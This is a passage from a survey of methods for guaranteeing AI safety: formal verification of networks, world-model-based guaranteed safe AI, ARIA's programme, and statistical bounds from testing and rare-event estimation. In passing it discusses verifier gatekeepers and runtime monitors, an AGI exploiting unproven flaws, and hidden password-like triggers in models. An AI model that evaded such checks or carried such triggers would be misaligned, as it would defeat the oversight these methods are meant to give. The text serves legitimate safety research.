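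Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues object in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the models being verified are unlike those used in practice, since the competition's networks are much smaller than language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest, VGG16, is more than a thousand times smaller than these language models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, to certify that its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Changes that small probably don't turn the prompt into any other actual prompt. The certificates are also closer to well-tested estimates than to proofs, because they depend on a safety multiplier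 that the researchers chose by experiment. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but some of those results were wrong. At 2.0, sampling found no wrong results.

*BEAVER* (2025) handles larger language models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by computing sound bounds on the probability that a model's output for a given prompt satisfies a stated property. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the prompt. If a tool has found acceptable continuations with a total probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with 0.04, the chance of an acceptable output must lie between 0.90 and 0.96, whatever the remaining continuations contain. This method finds rare outputs that sampling would probably miss. But the bounds don't cover other prompts a user might type, whereas robustness proofs cover every input in a region.

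### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

Bound propagation follows a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of how the network solves its task. With that knowledge, researchers might be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

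Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, not just those close to one example. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, and the researchers could not manage it for inputs of more than four numbers.

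The researchers found a simple algorithm in the networks' weights. Attention forms a weighted average of the items in a sequence, and these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The number 60 therefore receives over 200,000 times the weight of 50, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. Because the result is an average, the researchers could prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking only the simpler sequences took about 2 to the power 25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

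Shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy. A proof using 2^21 operations guaranteed 70%, or 35% without one mathematical trick. These figures were lower because the proof had to use worst-case assumptions for every part of the network it did not analyse; the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network worked, and simplifications closer to the real weights gave better bounds.

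This suggests that a proof can measure how well researchers understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

Errors with no visible pattern are the obstacle to proofs about larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of three matrices (tables of weights) separately, every error was small. But nobody knew how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst combination, which made the proof's bound on accuracy useless. The true combined error was orders of magnitude smaller. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, estimates of the typical error might have to replace proofs.

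*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses a different problem, that people had to write each of these proofs by hand. A crosscoder breaks down a network's internal activity across many layers into features that people can often interpret. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. At each layer, the error is at most a constant K times the previous layer's error, plus a new error from replacing the network's activity with the features. If K were 2, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 over ten layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type but none for the whole model.

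Another option is to change the network until a proof is possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed a hard-to-verify operation from the model, replaced some attention components with short symbolic programs, and cut the mechanism down to three connections. A solver then proved that the modified model made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to its internal values would not alter the choice. This guarantee does not cover the original model. For brackets, an almost identical task, an exact version needed all 144 attention heads. In smaller experiments, ordinary retraining could restore the right behaviour by bypassing the installed program, so a correct output did not show that the model was using the verified mechanism.

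### With unlimited computing power

If a computer could solve all these problems instantly for networks of any size, it could settle any claim of the form "for every input in X, the output is in Y", as long as someone could write down X and Y. For a language model, developers would like X to be all prompts and Y to be all harmless texts.

Whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it, and neither is part of the network's input or output. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another with liver disease, and the prompt may not mention the disease. Developers could exclude every text that might harm anyone, but that would rule out most medical advice.

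Some texts, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but a formal definition of them would have to cover paraphrases, translations, coded versions and instructions spread over several innocent-looking answers. Dolcetti and colleagues similarly point out that the desired properties of generative models in general are harder to identify and formalise than those of a network that picks a label.

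A developer could train a second network to score texts for harm and define Y as the set of texts that score below 0.1. This Y is precise, and the imaginary computer could prove that a model's answers always stay inside it. But the theorem would be about the second network's scores. If that network scored a certain kind of dangerous text below 0.1, the model could produce such texts and the theorem would still hold.

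The competition includes a small example of this problem. In a test called safeNLP, small networks perform tasks such as recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took each such sentence, generated rewordings, turned them all into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. A verifier checks whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Both leading tools solved all 1,080 problems. In 662 of them, they found a point in the box that the network got wrong, and in the other 418 they proved that there was no such point. Those proofs give little assurance about meaning, because a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and points inside it may correspond to no sentence or to one that means something else.

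### Narrow properties of narrow components

These objections are much weaker when a network's inputs and outputs are measurements. Some networks in the competition estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. α,β-CROWN proved 45 properties of these networks and found counterexamples to 17 more. Other networks predict settings for an electricity grid, and engineers want to know whether the predictions could break the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. The tool proved that they could not in 62 of 69 cases and found violations in 6. The allowed sets are ranges of hours, volts and watts, which engineers already know how to specify. Each counterexample is also useful because it is an exact input on which the network fails.

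It is less clear how much these proofs have improved safety in practice. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that the methods had limited real-world validation and could handle only systems of limited size.

A narrow network can also be part of a system that contains a language model. Suppose Ana's gate uses a small network to score the risk of each deletion request from the number of files, their total size and their age. She could prove that adding files never lowers the score, and that any request to delete more than 1,000 files scores high enough to need her approval. A single "if" statement in the gate could enforce the 1,000-file rule instead, and would be simpler and easier to check. The proof that adding files never lowers the score is harder to replace, because it also covers the smaller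 requests, which she uses the network to judge.

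## Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

Whether a deletion or a message does harm depends on its effects outside the computer. A proof about harm therefore needs a mathematical description of the world as well as of the system. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, guaranteed safe AI combines such a description, called a world model, with a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier. The world model describes what each of the system's outputs could cause, and the verifier's result holds if the world behaves as described.

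In the formal version, π (pi) is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might come next. The specification ψ (psi) assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier V computes this value, or a range that contains it. The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within limits that society has set, for example between 0.999999 and 1.

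The definition also sets a demanding condition, that the world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. But nobody has to understand the neural network, because the verifier must approve whatever the network proposes before it can affect the world.

### Levels of world model and specification

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or other robots. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. For the robot, the levels might look like this:

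| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The robot learns from recordings of past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own | An AI system proposes traffic models, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to theirs |
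| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | Engineers have checked every rule about how workers and forklifts move |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | A proof from physics that the robot can stop within 0.4 metres |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The control program never sends "drive" and "brake" together |

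Level 5 requires a property to hold in every possible world, which is often attainable for properties of software alone. "The robot never hits anyone" can't meet that standard, because in some possible worlds the floor is covered in ice. Proofs about outcomes therefore need level 4 or below. Known physics is accurate enough for level 4 in everyday conditions, though the calculations could be immense. Engineers can also mix levels, for example by using a stronger model for the robot's brakes than for the workers.

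The ranking of specifications goes from 0 to 7:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot has no safety requirement |
| 1 | The opinion of human judges | A panel watches the robot at work |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | The robot is at rest whenever anything touches it |
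| 4 | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | The robot is at rest whenever a person touches it, and a network identifies people |
| 5 | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | An AI system drafts the site's safety rules, and people check each one |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for broad safety properties | A formal definition of injury that includes indirect causes |
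| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | Safety, privacy, fair treatment of workers and all else they value |

Level 4 has the weakness of any specification that relies on a neural network, since the theorem concerns whatever the network classifies as a person. Dalrymple and colleagues also exclude specifications without an upper limit, such as "deliver as many packages as possible", so that a system can satisfy the requirement completely and stop. Their third ranking, for verifiers, runs from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, and level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

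### Allowing for everything a person might do

Nobody can predict exactly where a warehouse worker will walk, so a verifier can instead use a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. If a robot is safe in every case the model allows, it is safe in every real case. Proofs about neural networks use the same method when they enclose a ReLU between straight lines.

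Suppose the robot needs half a second to detect a person and stop, and rolls up to 0.4 metres in that time. If no worker moves faster than 3 metres per second, the gap between the robot and a worker can shrink by at most 3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 metres. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.9 metres will therefore stop before anyone touches it, whichever way the worker moves.

This proof assumes that nobody steps out from behind a shelf less than 1.9 metres away. It also assumes a maximum speed for people, which a worker running for an exit might exceed. Engineers could raise that maximum to 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter, but the braking distance would then be 6.9 metres. The model would be sound about human speed but too cautious to use, because the robot would hardly move in a busy warehouse.

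The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers can assign probabilities to some uncertainties but not others. They may know from tests how often the brakes fail, but not how likely workers are to behave in a given way. The model can instead include every pattern of worker behaviour that the engineers can't rule out, and the verifier has to check all of them. If the chance of a collision per shift would be one in a million with careful workers and one in 10,000 with careless workers, the guaranteed upper limit is one in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.

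The approach works for walking because bodies have physical limits, but it works much less well for language. If the model allows readers to do anything after reading a message, any message could be followed by harm, so the verifier rejects every message. Restricting the model to plausible readers would require predicting people's behavior after all. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept that it is a poor fit for chatbots and recommend it for better-understood settings such as power grids and supply chains.

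### When the world model is wrong

A proof about the robot is only as good as the model of the warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for taking errors in the model into account. Suppose engineers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step, and they have proved that the policy is safe for n steps if the model is right. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at the first two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)². Continuing in this way gives:

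> P(the policy is safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.0001, this is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours, and 99% confidence over a year would require an ε of about one in three billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far, stays below ε. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 1,000 steps but zero for 10,000. Both figures are lower bounds, and the real probability of safety may be much higher because many modelling errors cause no harm.

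A larger difficulty is that ε depends on what the robot does. In Delgrange's example, a robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. An error rate measured in the corridor does not measure the model's accuracy in the shortcut, and a robot that searches for faster routes is likely to find places like this.

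Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. If each of 100 periods has a 99% guarantee, the overall guarantee is only about 37%. The benefit comes from starting each period with new measurements and a corrected model.

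They also recommend a runtime monitor, which compares incoming measurements with the world model and switches to a backup system when the two disagree. Critics have asked why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring. It needs monitoring because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. The monitor can't prevent an accident that is itself the first sign of a modelling error.

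A backup can also make the proof shorter, because the verifier then has to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the main controller's next step or two. For the robot, the backup is the brake, so a repeated proof about the next second replaces a proof about a whole shift, although someone still has to prove that the brake works.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make a much stronger claim, that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They want powerful AI programs to carry machine-checkable proofs that they meet their specifications, and hardware that refuses to run any other program. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Their argument has five steps:

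1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
4. An adversary can manipulate beliefs and evidence, but even a superintelligence can't prove a falsehood. Proof is therefore the only completely trustworthy information.
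5. People therefore need an infrastructure with explicit, checked proofs of safety.

Step 1 is an established theorem. "Model" here means any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms.

Step 2 is correct for a machine that the axioms describe completely, because a check of every state would reveal any violation. But a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist that nobody is able to find. The step fails when the description is incomplete. For example, if the axioms describe the lock on a laboratory door but not the hinges, the statement "nobody gets in without a key" has no proof. This is true even if the real hinges are solid, because the axioms also fit a door whose hinges lift off.

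The hundreds of errors that Claude found in well-tested libraries support step 3. But attackers have limits too, and a flaw may be as hard to find as a proof.

Step 4 is right about checking proofs, as long as the trusted base is sound, but it doesn't cover the assumptions behind them. We need evidence to judge whether the laboratory's lock can withstand a particular drill, and by the same argument an adversary could manipulate that evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro partly recognise this. Their list of open problems includes sensors that provably work and hardware that provably detects every physically possible attack. They also acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device.

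Even if every step were correct, the argument would show only that nothing except proof can provide certainty. People might still control AGI by other means at an acceptable level of risk. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which accepts probabilistic guarantees and treats proof as one of several complementary methods. A weaker version of their claim, that complex systems without proofs usually contain flaws and more capable attackers will find more of them, is easier to defend.

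### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Critics object that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors, but they could not prove that the rover would land. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI agree that every guarantee about the world is a guarantee about a model of it, but they disagree with critics about how good the models can be.

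Biological systems can be hard to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Data about the starting conditions are also scarce. Google researchers needed 1.4 million gigabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

These figures are strong evidence against exact simulation of people, but a sound over-approximation doesn't have to be exact. To prove that a tank of water won't boil, an engineer needs upper limits on its starting temperature and on the heat going in, not the position of every molecule. The objection about missing data therefore fails where such limits are enough, but it holds where small differences grow quickly. If uncertainty doubles at every step, an error of 1 unit grows to 1,024 units after ten steps,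 and the model's bounds soon include almost every outcome.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a predictable world. If an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

This is a good answer to the claim that such models are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that the verifier will have one. The verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI system might propose, while the system needs accurate predictions about only one plan and can correct its course along the way. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can read, and it may not exist until the system is already dangerous. An AI system can also cause harm by accident, without any plan.

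Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, raises further objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). One is that neural networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large to verify. This is still true, since the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. But in guaranteed safe AI, a verifier can check a network's proposals instead of its weights. This works for a delivery schedule or a computer program, which the verifier can check without examining the network, but not when the network steers a robot directly, because the network is then the policy that must be verified.

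Tegmark and Omohundro would solve this by translating what networks have learned into ordinary code. So far, researchers have managed such translation only for very small networks or narrow tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system may need to be an AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when people can read the model, because a safety inspector can then read the robot's proof and object that people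 sometimes run faster than 3 metres per second. The advantage mostly disappears if the model is a huge neural network. Whether a world model is worth the effort has to be decided case by case, and neither side has shown that its answer holds in general.

Some proposals would use AI only as a tool for producing verified software, not as an agent. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform such software at many tasks, and considers the arrangement unstable. Anyone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Defenders answer that a gate in front of a dangerous machine blocks a bad command whether it comes from a tool or an agent. That is true only of machines that have gates, so the argument depends on almost everyone installing them, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard.

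Critics expected AI to help with writing proofs, but doubted it would help much with world models and specifications until it was too late. Defenders reply that AI assistants will soon help experts write models, as they already help programmers write code. Claude's library proofs show how much AI can help with proofs, but there has been no comparable breakthrough in world models. Delgrange notes that current methods for verifying a system as it learns either need an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large settings, and writes that in open-ended environments "such assumptions collapse". Delgrange proposes agents that learn a world model and continually check how far they can trust it, but this is a research agenda, not yet a working system.

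### The DNA synthesiser

Both sides use machines that make DNA to order as a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus, and propose that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Whether such a proof is possible depends on what "safety" means.

The most ambitious version requires a proof that each sequence is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro write that AI should produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds says that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material found in people does. The timescale is a guess,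 but the criticism is sound. No one has such a world model, and the harm also depends on what the buyer does with the sequence.

An over-approximation would be easier. Viruses have to enter cells to infect them, so a screening program could reject any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. It would compare that protein with those on the surface of human cells, and would need to model only a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres wide. The program would also reject some useful gene therapies. To be sound, it could never miss a dangerous match, but current predictions of how proteins bind are only estimates. It would also cover only harm from viruses, not other dangers such as toxins.

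In the easiest version, a biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine makes only the sequences on it. Defenders of the proposal have since explained that they meant this version, though it is a much weaker requirement than "provably safe for humans". The proof involves no biology. The machine's check is essentially Ana's gate with a list of sequences in place of a folder, and existing methods could verify the software.

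The hardware is harder to verify. Someone might open the machine and control its chemistry directly, so a complete proof would need a model of physical attacks. A buyer would also need to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no extra wiring or replaced chip. Researchers would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence, and the board has no complete world model either. A list of banned pathogens would be less restrictive but might miss a slightly altered pathogen.

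The critics are therefore right that a proof can't show DNA is harmless, but a machine can provably enforce a list, as the defenders say. That would be valuable, though the guarantee would cover only what the machine makes. The board would still have to judge what is safe for people.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through a programme whose first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 in three areas: tools for writing models and proofs, training AI systems to use those tools, and applications. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped that this would build agreement that powerful AI should act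 only through verified gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway, which made a specialised team seem much less valuable. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

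ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. It relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now calls false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Because gates protect only the machines that have them, this weakens the defenders' reply to Hatfield-Dodds.

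Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, has taken over as director. The revised thesis has two areas, tools and applications. The tools should let large groups of AI agents write models and proofs while people check the specifications and assumptions. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between sites such as power stations and air traffic control centres. An earlier US programme provides a good precedent. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

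Proving that a firewall is secure requires a model of computers and attackers, but not of society or the human body. The programme has therefore moved towards the kind of proof that already works best. ARIA changed course mainly in response to faster AI progress, before the second round of physical applications could test the more ambitious idea, so the change doesn't show that the idea failed. ARIA said existing projects would continue to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. But ARIA has not yet published a demonstration of an advanced AI system acting in a complex physical setting under a quantitative guarantee.

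Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, either before the programme ends in late 2027 or through later work by others. The thesis lists as an open problem how the recipient of a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them. A buyer of a DNA synthesiser would face the same difficulty. The thesis also suggests that verification of scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems and the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that an epidemic model doesn't contradict itself, but checking whether the model matches the epidemic would still require data.

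## Probability bounds from testing

Testing can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate without a world model, a formal specification or access to the network's weights. It requires many trials, a way to recognise failures and a strong assumption about where the trials come from.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, and that no trial affects another. Statisticians call such trials i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), because each one comes separately from the same unchanging source. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the tester can rule out every p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p she can't rule out solves this equation:

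> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Three million trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a million. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day could still fail a thousand times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need three billion trials without a failure, as many as three days of use.

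The 95% is a sampling probability, so it does not measure how likely this particular system is to be good. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 990 fail on average once in a million uses and 10 never fail. About 50 of the 990 will complete three million trials without a failure, so only 10 of the roughly 60 models with a clean record have a failure rate below one in a million. To turn a clean record into a degree of belief, the tester also needs a prior, an opinion about likely failure rates formed before the test.

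### Reliability that testing can't show

Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls aim for a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 on a flight of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to confirm this by testing. If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights, the first failure comes after an average of 10 billion hours of operation. Reaching that total would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

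Engineers hoped to shorten the wait by recording how the failure rate fell with each bug they fixed, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another idea was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. But the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and testers can't confirm independence at such low failure rates either.

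Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest", as he and Lorenzo Strigini had also argued in 1993. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can still quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

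The result applies to AI because it doesn't depend on how the software works. AI developers can often test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 months. But language models receive inputs constantly, and someone has to judge every output. At one minute per output, a person working around the clock would take almost six years to judge three million.

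Developers therefore use other AI models as judges, but these miss some failures. If a judge detects each failure with probability s, the limit rises to 3/(s × n), so a judge that detects half of the failures doubles the limit.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal 999 times may produce dangerous instructions the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information about each prompt than recording only whether one answer was bad.

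They then look at how the highest p grows as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. In other words, each tenfold increase in prompts should divide −ln p by the same amount. In this invented example, it halves each time:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that its answer is bad | Source |
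|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but the trend suggests a serious risk of failure at 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test. In their main experiment, an AI model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

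Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

This forecast is useful as a warning, but it is not a guarantee, because no theorem limits how often or by how much it will be too low. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion daily uses requires a factor of a million. They also assumed that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source.

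### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers can also try to estimate a failure's probability without waiting for it to happen in ordinary samples. One approach is importance sampling, which makes dangerous inputs more common in the test and then adjusts the result to reflect how rare they are in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester puts the word in every prompt and finds that the model fails on 10% of them. The failure rate in ordinary use is then 10% of one in a million, or one in ten million. This method takes only a few hundred trials in this case, but the tester has to know about the word beforehand.

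In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that uses the model's internals. They tested how well each method could estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token, using three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. They ran about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

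The internal method records the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token, and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the splitting method only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

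Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in methods that analyze the network's internals, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model contained a trigger that worked like a password, no feasible search would find it, but it might still be possible to estimate how often random text would set it off by analyzing the network.

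Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found a weakness in the earlier comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The internal method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

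Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. For example, nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a combined probability of one in a billion. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a safety limit, the method that overestimates may be better.

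The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since produced a method that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, using much less computation than sampling. The networks are untrained and have random weights, so the result is only weak evidence about trained models. It supports the idea that analysing a network's structure can replace sampling, which the centre hopes to develop into a general theory of heuristic arguments.

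All of these estimates also require someone to specify the input distribution exactly. Wu and Hilton drew each token of their test text independently, whereas the tokens in users' text depend on one another. They also estimated the probability of a single output token, which is much simpler than a harmful plan.

### When use differs from testing

Even if the model doesn't change, the 3/n rule fails when the trials are less varied than they seem. Suppose three million test prompts consist of 3,000 basic prompts with 1,000 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a prompt pass or fail together. The test then has only 3,000 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

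A bound from testing can be just as wrong if the mix of prompts changes in use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests that involve a certain old file system, and such requests make up one in a million test prompts. The model has about a 97% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. If its customers turn out to be companies with old computers, and 1% of their requests involve that file system, it will fail on one request in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that is 100,000 failures, a hundred times the maximum the test seemed to imply.

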